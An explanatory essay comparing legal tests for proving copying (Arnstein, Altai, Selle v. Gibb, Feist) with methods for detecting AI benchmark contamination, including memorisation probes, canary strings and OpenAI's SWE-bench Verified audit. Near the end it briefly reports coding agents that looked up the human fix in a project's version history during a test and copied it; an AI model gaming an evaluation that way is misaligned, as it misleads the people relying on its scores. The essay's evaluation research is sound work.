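# Legal tests for software similarity and the detection of benchmark contamination

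## What benchmark contamination is and how it resembles copying

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test items, their solutions or close variants in an AI model's training data. A model trained on a test question may give the right answer from memory, so its score may overstate its ability. Courts have dealt with a similar problem in software copyright since the 1980s. When two programs look alike, a judge has to decide whether one programmer copied from the other or both wrote what any competent programmer would have written. Judges have developed tests for such cases, computer scientists have built detectors for plagiarised code, and AI evaluators now have detectors for contamination.

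### Benchmarks and gold solutions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as "standardized tests" for AI, and people use the scores much as they use exam results. Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that AI companies use them to promote new models and other companies use them to decide which coding tools to buy. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports.

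Most items come with a reference answer, called the gold solution. For a multiple-choice question, this is the correct option. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it is a complete working function. SWE-bench, a widely used test of bug fixing, takes its items from 12 open-source Python projects. Each item pairs a bug report with the gold patch, the code change that human developers made to fix the bug. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its repaired code passes a set of hidden tests.

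The marking accepts any program that passes the tests and does not compare the model's code with the gold patch. A large task may have many passing solutions, so a close match with the gold patch needs some explanation. For a very short task, the explanation may be that there was hardly any other way to write the code.

### How test items reach training data

Developers gather training text on such a scale that *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls the intake of benchmark items "nearly inevitable". *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes:

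- A web crawler copies the benchmark's own files from a public repository.
- Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups repeat the items, often in other words.
- Collections of questions and answers for fine-tuning, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, include benchmark-like material.
- Someone puts the items in on purpose, to climb a leaderboard.

A crawler can also pick up SWE-bench's gold patches without touching the benchmark, because they are ordinary changes to popular projects and were public before the benchmark existed. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) adds leaks after release, when people's interactions with a working model expose it to test items. The survey also separates leaks of the question alone from leaks that include the answer, which the model could then remember.

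Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "contamination". *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test items, paraphrased items, and new items from the same source as the test, such as the other half of a random split. Including the last group makes the term very broad. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmaxxing" for training aimed at a benchmark without its test items, and "benchleaking" only for cases where the training data includes the test items themselves. The narrower usage is better for a comparison with copying, because practising on similar problems is not copying.

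The narrow kind of contamination is fairly common. Qin and colleagues tested four public base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training. They showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models produced other questions from the same test, along with the reference answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the answer all matched. By that rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9%. A model can have memorized an item without reproducing it in response to a particular prompt, so a result of zero would not have shown that the training data was clean.

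One remedy is to keep the test secret. NIST does this in a testing programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It is too late to do this for most published benchmarks.

### Why a memorised answer misleads

Memorisation means producing an answer because it, or a close variant, was in the training data, while generalisation means producing an answer that the model would have reached without seeing the item. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example of memorisation. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, includes the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model receives only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, it very likely saw the question in training, because nothing in those two words suggests Louis.

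OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explains the company's decision to stop reporting scores on that benchmark, compares contamination to handing students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who saw nothing. *When Benchmarks Leak* puts the same thing as an inequality:

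Perf(f_con, D_test) > Perf(f_clean, D_test)

Here f_con is the contaminated model, f_clean is a model whose training data did not contaminate the test, D_test is the benchmark, and Perf is the score. The evaluator wants the right-hand side, which measures how well the model would do on problems it has not seen. Usually the evaluator has only the left-hand side, because nobody has trained the clean model.

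### Exposure, source and effect

People who call a score contaminated often confuse three questions: whether the test item was in the training data, whether the model's answer came from it, and whether the score rose because of it.

Suppose a benchmark item requires a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The gold solution is one line, `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which drops duplicates, sorts the rest and takes the second-to-last number. A model's training data includes a blog post containing the item and its solution, and the model writes exactly that line and passes. Exposure is certain, but the other two answers depend on what an otherwise identical model trained without the post would have written.

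| The twin writes | Was the item in the training data? | Did the answer come from it? | Did the score rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same line | Yes | No | No |
| A longer loop that also passes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A program that fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the model took its answer from the blog but could have passed without it. The "no" on source in the top row is debatable, because the model might have drawn the line from the post, as a student may recite a proof they could also have worked out. But the post made no difference to what the model wrote, which is what matters to someone measuring ability.

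A leak can also raise a model's score without making its program visibly resemble the leaked material. A model that has learned one unstated requirement of the hidden tests can write its own program to meet it and pass when models without that knowledge fail.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) argues for distinguishing exposure from its effect, and shows by experiment that exposed models can still get most answers wrong. Singh wrote 2,048 new four-option tasks in which the right option depended on a private fact that no model could deduce. He then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. One adapter in each pair was trained on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the remaining half, so every task could be tested with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points. The exposed models still got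 only 28% to 36% of the tasks right, against 25% for guessing, although each record had appeared 32 times in their training. Singh ran the adapters well below full strength, so the size of the gain is specific to his set-up.

Qin and colleagues merge the two questions. They recompute each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's score on HumanEval falls from 100 to 3.66. But 3.66% is the share of problems for which they found no leak. They are treating the model as if it would have failed every leaked problem had it not seen it, which is hard to believe of a current model on short programming exercises. The number is sound as a lower bound, and the researchers call it conservative. But they also present it as a measure of how much leaked items contributed to the score, which can't be measured without a clean twin.

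Cheng and colleagues report that some researchers define contamination by its effect, using "non-contamination" for overlap that does not raise scores. Under this definition, nobody can say whether a benchmark is contaminated until they have measured the effect, and there is no separate term for what was in the data.

### The parallel with a copyright dispute

In a software copyright dispute, a later program resembles an earlier one in places, and its programmer may have had access to the earlier code. The defence is often independent creation, meaning that the programmer produced the similar work without copying. When benchmark contamination is suspected, the benchmark item and its gold solution correspond to the earlier program, the model's answer corresponds to the later one, and exposure in training corresponds to access. Generalisation takes the place of independent creation as the rival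 explanation for the similarity.

Judge Walker's opinion in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992) concerns a programmer, Claude Arney, who left Computer Associates for Altai and took the source code for ADAPTER, a component that let a scheduling program run on different IBM operating systems. Arney used it to write a similar component for Altai, and about 30% of his code came from ADAPTER. When Computer Associates sued, Altai locked away his copy of ADAPTER's code and had eight programmers who had not worked on the earlier version rewrite the component. The new version contained none of ADAPTER's code, but Computer Associates said that its structure was still too similar.

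Walker noted that programmers aim for efficiency and that a task may have only a few efficient structures, so people working separately may well design the same one. Finding the same efficient structure in two programs is then about as good a sign of independent work as of copying. Under its three-step test, the court removes such elements before comparing the programs. The same point applies to benchmarks, since plenty of programmers would write the one-line function above without help from a blog.

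What counts as standard is not always easy to tell. One task that Qin and colleagues examined asked for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no vocal ranges, though the hidden tests checked all four. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions, it included the four ranges. They may have leaked from the tests, but the model could also have learned them from harmony textbooks, which print ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. The difference between the model and its predecessor is harder to explain without a leak. Across 66 tasks, an automatic judge found hidden requirements of this sort in the newer model's lists for 34 tasks and in the older model's for 6.

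Two differences between copyright cases and benchmark evaluation limit what evaluators can borrow from the law. First, a court asks whether the defendant unlawfully took something the law protects, while an evaluator asks what the model can do. Second, copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. A model that learned the trick to a hard problem from a leaked solution, then wrote its own code, might have taken nothing protected, yet its score would be misleading. Conversely, a model may reproduce a long solution word for word when it could have written a working one itself. This might raise a copyright problem, but the score would still be accurate.

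The other difference is that a model's access to the benchmark is usually hidden. Altai knew what Arney had taken because he told them, and for the rewritten program the trial court assumed access and moved on to comparing the programs. Evaluators seldom have such an admission. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI developers on disclosure, found that they were most secretive about training data and computing power, and that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Developers could not always answer even if asked, because training collections are often too large for their makers to be sure what is in them, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* notes.

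### False positives and AUC

Evaluators who cannot inspect the training data fall back on detectors, which give each item a score for how strongly the evidence points to a leak. Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Suppose that someone tests one on ten items whose history is known, five leaked and five clean, and gets these scores:

| Leaked items | Clean items |
|---|---|
| 95 | 67 |
| 88 | 45 |
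| 74 | 28 |
| 52 | 19 |
| 31 | 8 |

If the detector flags everything above 60, it catches three of the five leaked items and wrongly flags one clean item, which scored 67. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags, here one in five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 30 catches all five leaked items but flags two clean ones, which raises the false positive rate to 40%.

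The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random leaked item scores above a random clean one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The five leaked and five clean items in the table form 25 pairs. The leaked items at 95, 88 and 74 score above all five clean items, the one at 52 scores above four, and the one at 31 scores above three. The leaked item therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

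A detector with a respectable AUC can still miss most contaminated datasets when few false positives are allowed. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on whole datasets, some of which the models had seen in training. One method, which corrects a model's predictions for how easily the text compresses, had an AUC of 0.759 but caught only 14.7% of the seen datasets at a 5% false positive rate. The two best methods had AUCs of 0.952 and 0.961, but at the same false positive rate the first caught 89.3% and the second 69.8%.

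Most of the items a detector flags can be clean even when its false positive rate is low. If 20 items in a benchmark of 1,000 leaked, a detector with a 5% false positive rate that catches all 20 will also flag about 49 of the 980 clean ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged items would then be clean.

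## Inferring copying from access and similarity

A plaintiff in a US copyright case has to prove that the defendant took material from the earlier work, which lawyers call copying in fact, and that the taking was unlawful. Someone investigating a benchmark score only needs to know whether copying in fact occurred. Direct evidence of it is rare in court, as it is in benchmark investigations, so judges usually infer it from the defendant's access to the earlier work and the similarity between the two works.

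### Copying in fact and unlawful taking

Courts usually cite *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946) for separating the question of copying from the question of unlawful taking. The case came from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York that later decided *Altai*. The songwriter Ira Arnstein had accused Cole Porter of stealing his tunes. Judge Frank wrote that a plaintiff can prove copying with the defendant's admission or with circumstantial evidence, usually evidence of access. Experts may analyze the two works and testify about whether one came from the other. Whether the taking was unlawful depended on how ordinary listeners would react to the songs, so Frank gave musical experts very little say on that question. Courts call the standard for unlawful taking "substantial similarity", though many use the same phrase for the likeness that helps to prove copying.

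How much similarity the plaintiff needs depends on the evidence of access. If the works have nothing in common, no amount of access proves copying. If there is evidence of access and some similarity, the jury decides whether the similarity is enough. Without evidence of access, the similarity must be striking, so close that the two people could not have reached the same result independently. Frank's court listened to recordings and decided that the similarities could not prove copying by themselves, but could if Porter had access. One of Arnstein's songs had sold more than a million copies, so a jury might well believe that Porter knew it. The court sent the case to trial.

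### The steps of the inference

The argument for copying runs as follows:

1. The defendant had access to the earlier work.
2. The later work shares certain features with it.
3. Someone without access would probably not have produced those features.
4. The two works did not take the features from a common source.
5. So the defendant probably copied them from the earlier work.

A defendant can challenge step 3 by showing that the features are commonplace or that the task dictates them. Direct evidence of independent creation is a stronger defense because it defeats the conclusion of copying however similar the works are.

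The Bee Gees used both defences in the Seventh Circuit's *Selle v. Gibb* (1984). Ronald Selle, who believed that "How Deep Is Your Love" copied his song, had played it two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies. A music professor testified that 24 of the 34 notes in the song's opening eight bars matched the Bee Gees' in pitch and position, and that nobody could have written the two songs independently. The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge set aside the verdict, and the appeals court affirmed. The Bee Gees had a tape of themselves working out the tune, and Selle had nothing to contradict it. His expert also hadn't said how unusual the matching passages were. The defence had prepared a recording that mixed pieces of both songs with a Beatles song, Beethoven's Fifth and two of Barry Gibb's earlier songs, and the judges heard at least superficial similarities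 among them all. The shared notes might have come from melodies common in pop music or from the Bee Gees' own earlier songs.

The Seventh Circuit said that unusual or intricate passages are better evidence of copying, and so are repeated mistakes, which is why some publishers plant mistakes on purpose. Even a single brief phrase could prove copying if its treatment was idiosyncratic enough, according to the Second Circuit's *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co* (1946). The plaintiff in that case lost because the shared notes were a trite sequence that coincidence could adequately explain, and the Second Circuit upheld the ruling. Many bug fixes are only a few lines long, so the distinction between idiosyncratic and trite material also matters for gold patches.

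Copying does not have to be conscious. George Harrison lost a case over "My Sweet Lord" because the court found that he had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine", which had been the most popular song in the United States for five weeks. This makes the idea easier to apply to a language model, because nobody has to establish the model's intentions. Evidence of independent creation is harder to apply. The Eleventh Circuit (1986) held that uncontradicted testimony of independent creation fully negates a claim of infringement, but a model cannot give such testimony. Its written reasoning is the closest equivalent to the Bee Gees' songwriting tape, but a model can reproduce a memorized answer and then write a derivation for it.

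Courts do not calculate probabilities here, but the logic is easier to see in odds:

odds of copying after the comparison = odds before it × P(similarity | copying) / P(similarity | no copying)

Evidence of access raises the odds of copying before the works are compared. Striking similarity is similarity that someone working independently would be very unlikely to produce. Suppose the odds of copying start at 1 to 99 and copying would always produce the similarity in question. If one in ten people working without the earlier work would also produce it, the odds rise to 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. If only one in 10,000 would, the probability is about 99%. If the starting odds are zero, however, no similarity can raise them. The Seventh Circuit likewise reasoned that if a composer has kept a song under lock and key, no similarity can show that someone else heard it.

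The formula also explains a disputed rule that the more access a defendant had, the less similarity a plaintiff must show. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, abandoned its version in 2020. The rule is reasonable for proving copying in fact, because access changes the starting odds. It makes no sense for proving unlawful taking, because the amount someone took does not depend on how easily they could have obtained the work.

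### LiCoEval's threshold for code

P(similarity | no copying) is hard to estimate because a good programmer or model writes plenty of code that resembles existing code, even without copying. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to find a threshold of similarity above which independent creation was no longer a plausible explanation. They were interested in licensing because people who reuse open-source code have to follow its licence terms, and cannot do so if a model reproduces the code without stating those terms. They needed a model with public training data for the experiment, so they chose WizardCoder-15B, which solved 52.4% of HumanEval.

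To build a group of functions that WizardCoder had trained on, they first extracted about 74.8 million Python functions from its training data. They kept those with a docstring (a written description of what the function does), a body of more than six lines and no syntax errors. They left out functions that belonged to a class, because these depend more on surrounding code. From the remaining 2,628,395 they drew 10,000 at random.

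The unseen group came from another collection of GitHub files. The researchers took functions from projects with restrictive licences, which the makers of WizardCoder's training data had tried to exclude. Developers copy code between projects, so the researchers also checked each function against the training data. They used hashing to estimate Jaccard similarity, the share of two functions' combined 5-grams that appear in both, and discarded any function that matched a training function at a threshold of 0.2. They drew 10,000 functions from the 157,273 that remained.

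WizardCoder then received the header comments, imports, function name, arguments and docstring for each function, and wrote the body. The researchers recorded four features:

- text similarity between the model's body and the original, taking the highest of three standard measures on a scale from 0 to 1
- the number of lines in the original body
- the original's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function and rises with each decision point
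- the number of comments that were identical in both versions

Text similarity was usually higher for functions in the training data than for unseen ones, but it did not separate the two groups on its own. Some completions of unseen functions scored a perfect 1, mostly because simple functions leave little room for variation. Long, complex functions leave more room, and programmers word their comments in many different ways. Xu and colleagues therefore called a completion strikingly similar only if the original had more than 10 lines and a complexity above 3, the text similarity was above 0.6, and at least one comment was identical.

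They set this threshold on the first 20,000 functions and then tested it on 20,000 new ones with WizardCoder and Poro-34B-chat, a general model trained on the same code.

| Functions | Model | Trained-on functions flagged | Unseen functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | WizardCoder | 24 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 |
| New sample | WizardCoder | 31 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 |
| New sample | Poro-34B-chat | 2 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 |

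The lack of false positives matters only in the new sample, because the researchers had looked at the original sample when they chose the threshold. No false positives in 10,000 trials means the true rate is probably below 0.03%. Five developers and three software lawyers reviewed the 33 flagged pairs from the new sample without knowing where the code came from. On average, they thought independent creation could be ruled out in 32 of them.

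However, Xu and colleagues accept that the threshold may miss many copies. It flagged at most 0.31% of the functions in the training data, though this is partly because a model does not memorise everything it trains on. In one of their examples, the model reproduced a 27-line function with a text similarity of 0.88, but the function did not count because its complexity was only 2 and no comments matched. A function without comments can never qualify, even if the model reproduces every character.

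The measured false positive rate may also be too low. To make sure the functions were unseen, the researchers had to remove any that resembled something in the training data, so the unseen group has unusually little of the standard code that two programmers are most likely to write alike.

The threshold also does not account for common sources. In the researchers' main example of striking similarity, WizardCoder reproduced a file's code for connecting to Google Sheets, including six comments. Those comments come from Google's sample program, which a great many projects have copied. The match is good evidence that WizardCoder memorised the code, but it could have memorised it from any of those projects, and Selle's lawyers would have faced the same objection.

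Xu and colleagues then ran 14 models on 4,187 functions that were long and complex enough to qualify. The three best at coding, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced strikingly similar code for 0.88%, 1.12% and 2.01% of the functions respectively. Codestral-22B had the highest rate, 2.17%, and GLM-4-9B-Chat had no cases. When the researchers asked for the licence, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave any correct answers for code under a copyleft licence, which requires derived software to carry the same terms.

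These figures are from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The functions were also among the most widely reused in open-source software, each appearing in at least 16 projects, so the rates should be lower for ordinary code. The 14 models had no unseen group, and most had undisclosed training data. The researchers assumed that a threshold set on WizardCoder would work for models that solved 90% of HumanEval, but those models presumably write standard solutions more consistently.

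In later work, *CodeGenLink* (2025) searches the web for the likely origin of generated code, so it does not need the training data. However, only a few of the links that models supply lead to the true origin. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model's output with that of a reference model and examines what the code does as well as its text.

*E2E-SWE* (2026) reports newer figures on verbatim overlap. In its 186 tasks, agents build whole programs from a specification, and overlap is the share of 12-grams in the agent's code that also occur in the original repository. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each and 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models, which may also have seen the repositories, never exceeded 50%. They worked from the same specifications, so the specifications can hardly have forced the Claude models' higher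 overlap. The Claude models still often failed tasks on which their overlap was high.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked by hand. The fixes for these tasks come from popular public projects, so a model is about as likely to have had access to them as Porter was to a song that sold a million copies. Steps 3 and 4 are harder, because a model that reproduces a fix may have worked it out from the task description or from general knowledge of the project.

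OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django, a web framework, did add it in version 4.1. A programmer might invent the same name, but the reasoning also identified its source, which is close to an admission of copying. Because this reasoning appeared while GPT-5.2 was solving the task in the ordinary way, it is better evidence that exposure affected an answer than anything a model recites on request.

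OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns, including writing the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. For the cases it rated strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strong examples it published, one for each model.

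The example from Gemini is the strongest. The prompt gave it only the ID, `django__django-11099`, and it described a bug that let usernames end with a line break. Nobody could work out that bug from the ID by reasoning. Gemini also named the right file and produced the correct fix, which makes the same small change to two lines, though it gave the right position for only one of them. The fix would not prove much by itself, because it changes only the end of a short text pattern, and many programmers would make the same change once they knew about the bug. However, Grosse's original bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, had suggested changing both the start and the end of the pattern, to `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. The developers changed only the end, to `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, and Gemini's version matches theirs.

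This rules out independent creation, but it does not show that Gemini trained on the benchmark. The number in the ID is the number of the proposed change on GitHub, so Gemini could have learned the connection there. It could have learned the new pattern from Django's released source code. An evaluator has the same problem either way, because the solution was in the training data. OpenAI also says that Gemini reproduced details of the task description verbatim, but Gemini mostly paraphrased them.

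Claude Opus 4.5 received a short description of a task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The task involved removing an automatic conversion of data. Opus named the right file and function and quoted a two-line comment and the four lines of code under it. A match this long and specific, including the comment, is striking by any of the courts' criteria, and it shows that Opus had memorised part of Astropy. It is not evidence that Opus had seen the fix, because the quoted lines are the ones that the gold patch deletes and the prompt already said that the conversion was to stop. The lines were in Astropy before the fix, and every model that attempts the task receives them as part of the code to repair.

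The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest. Its prompt contained the task ID and part of the bug report's title, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 named Django's login function and proposed that it stop early if the username or password was missing. OpenAI calls this "the exact gold patch", and the condition, `if username is None or password is None`, is the same. But GPT-5.2 put the check before the function looks for the username under another name, such as an email address, rather than after it as in the gold patch. Its version would therefore reject some valid logins.

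The matching line has innocent explanations. Any programmer who knew Django could find the function from the hint, and checking for both missing values is obvious. In the bug report itself, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin points out that both can be missing at that point. A later report, heindrickdumdum0217's *Security concerrn in ModelBackend*, shows that the line is also in Django's current code. GPT-5.2 may well have reproduced the line from its training data, but this answer would not prove that in court.

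OpenAI concluded that all the frontier models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions, and that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected this exposure. It also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

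The claim about exposure is very likely true, although of the three recitations only Gemini's proves that a model had been exposed to a solution. OpenAI did not publish the numbers needed to support the claim about gains. It did not report how many tasks produced strong evidence, or test the same questions on a model that had never been exposed to the fixes. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many "strong" cases a capable model would produce by inferring the fixes over 15 turns of prompting from GPT-5.

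In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task's ID and a little of its description, then revealed more in stages while human experts checked the models' answers for details that were not in the prompt. They found evidence of a leak in more than 65% of the tasks for every model tested. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or the general idea of the fix, which someone who knows the project could often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* supports this objection with an earlier result, in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark and up to 53% of the time for files from outside it. Chen and colleagues' stricter count is more convincing because it covers only tasks where the model produced actual code from the patch or details of the tests, which happened in more than 18% of them.

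In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) showed models the first 40% of a block of changed code and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 19.2% of the blocks from their benchmark almost word for word, against 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 also completed 13.8% of other blocks from the same projects, a comparison that helps to separate knowledge of the benchmark from knowledge of its projects. Comparing the two rates within each project gave a difference of 4.0 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Opus 5.5 has therefore memorised a good deal of these projects, but there is no clear sign that it knows the code in the benchmark better than the rest.

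A match in an ordinary benchmark run, where nobody is testing the model's memory, can have still other sources. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that 32.67% of successful patches were for tasks whose solution was in the bug report or its comments. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found agents that looked up the human fix in the project's version history during the test and copied it. This is copying, but from the test environment rather than from training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) blocks this kind of lookup but acknowledges that it cannot block memorisation.

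Inferring a lack of copying from a lack of similarity is less safe for evaluators than for courts. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' passing solutions with the gold patches, found little overlap and concluded that the agents had written their code independently. Under *Arnstein*, the lack of similarity would end the case, but a leak can help a model even when its code looks nothing like the gold patch.

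A model also does not necessarily use text that it can reproduce. Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 of the benchmark's blocks exactly when Cuadron and Gupta prompted it with each block's opening lines. When it worked on the same tasks normally, its solutions contained on average only 20% of the lines in those blocks.

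## Shared errors and planted markers as proof of copying

People working separately often reach the same right answer, because the question determines it, but they seldom make the same arbitrary mistake. A shared mistake is therefore much better evidence of copying. Such evidence also avoids the objection to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 example, in which the matching line was the obvious thing to write.

### The likelihood ratio of a shared error

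Suppose 90% of competent people answer a four-option question correctly and the rest split evenly among the three wrong options, about 3.3% for each. Suppose also that someone who copies always gives the same answer as the source. If two people share the right answer, the likelihood ratio for copying is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If they share a particular wrong answer, it is 1/0.033, or about 30. If the odds of copying start at 1 to 99, a shared right answer leaves the probability of copying at about 1%. One shared wrong answer raises it to 23%, and a second, on another question, raises it to 90%.

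The last step assumes that the two errors are independent. A misleading question also lowers the ratio. If 9% of people choose the same wrong option, a match on that option gives a ratio of only 11. Language models learn from much of the same text and probably share some misconceptions, so the best evidence is an error that nobody has a reason to make.

### The fictitious listings in *Feist*

The IT Law Wiki lists common errors as circumstantial evidence of copying. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas telephone company, planted invented subscribers in its directory to catch copiers. After Rural refused to license its listings to Feist Publications, Feist took them for a larger directory covering 11 telephone service areas. According to the U.S. Supreme Court (1991), 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had invented.

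Four of the 1,309 listings in Feist's directory that matched Rural's were for invented subscribers, which could only have come from Rural's directory or from someone who had copied it. The other 1,305 matches are weaker evidence of copying, despite their number, because an honest survey of the area would have found the same names and telephone numbers. However, the invented subscribers make it likely that Feist took these real listings from the same source.

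Two lower courts ruled for Rural. The Supreme Court accepted that Feist had copied the listings but reversed, because facts are not original and copyright in a collection of facts protects only what is original in their selection or arrangement. Rural's alphabetical list of subscribers was original in neither respect. Proving copying was therefore not enough for Rural to win, and an evaluator can likewise prove that a model trained on a benchmark without showing that its score is wrong.

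### Wrong gold answers and wrong options

Benchmarks contain accidental errors too. Repeating a wrong gold answer is a sign that a model has memorised it, but this raises the model's score, while a model that works out the correct answer loses a mark.

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, corrected a public test that asks which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. A panel of models flagged doubtful items, three lexicographers reviewed them, and the team changed 211 gold answers. An evaluator could count how often a model still gives the old answers, since a model that repeats many of them may have memorised them. However, if the panel's models had memorised a wrong gold answer, they would have agreed with it and probably not flagged it. A fair check for memorisation therefore needs errors that people found without help from models.

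The wrong options in a multiple-choice question can also reveal copying, because the author could have written many others. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a test that hides one wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. Commercial models often produced the exact option. A match is good evidence of copying when the option is arbitrary, but not when the visible options are 10, 20 and 30 and the missing one is 40.

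### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced its string in 2022 so that AI developers could search their training data for it and discard any document that contained it. If a model can recite the string, its training data included some of those documents.

*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards up to 15 points for putting a unique identifier, called a canary, in every file or for encrypting the test items. It awards another 15 for including a task that checks whether a model trained on the benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that several well-known benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have no canary. They would therefore lose the first 15 points.

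*Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced the BIG-bench canary string. The string is too long to guess, so these models must have trained on text that contained it. But that text need not have included the benchmark's tasks, because bloggers have quoted the string in posts about AI evaluation, and the makers of many later benchmarks built their own canaries around it.

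Gemini's recital of the canary is not enough to support the claim in an earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Google's Dave Orr has since confirmed that the company doesn't filter by canary but uses other methods to remove benchmark data, such as searching for the questions themselves. A blog post that quotes the canary but no questions would therefore pass Google's filter. Developers could use both methods, because searching for questions can catch copies that have lost their canary, and a canary filter can catch discussions of a benchmark that include the canary but quote no question exactly.

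A benchmark's makers can reduce ambiguity about which files leaked by putting different canaries in different places. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), the public files and the unpublished test items carry the same canary. When a model recites it, the makers can infer a leak of the unpublished items only if they know that the model's developers never had access to the public files. With a separate canary for each set, they would not need to know this.

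### Why the marker should be random

Membership inference methods are used to infer whether a text was in a model's training data from the model's behaviour on it, such as how well it predicts each word. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that these methods cannot prove training on ordinary text. Proof requires a known false positive rate, and measuring that rate would require training the same model again without the text, which outsiders can't do.

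Researchers have tried several substitutes. One is to test the model on texts published after its training ended, but newer texts also differ in subject and style, and those differences alone could make them less familiar to the model. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own detector, whose unseen datasets all postdate the models' training.

Another substitute is to compare a published text with drafts that the author kept private, but publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include Wikipedia articles and reviews that use the name.

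A random marker avoids both problems. Suppose a publisher draws a nine-digit number at random and hides it in a web page's code, where only crawlers are likely to find it. Later, someone measures how well a model predicts each of the N possible numbers and ranks them. If the model never saw the page, the publisher's number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The chance that it falls in the top k is

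false positive rate ≤ k / N

For a false positive rate of 1%, the real number has to rank in the top 1%. This bound holds whatever else the model trained on, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw. But it holds only if the publisher drew the number at random and nobody repeated it elsewhere. The BIG-bench canary has been repeated elsewhere, so the bound doesn't apply when the canary is used to prove that a model trained on the tasks.

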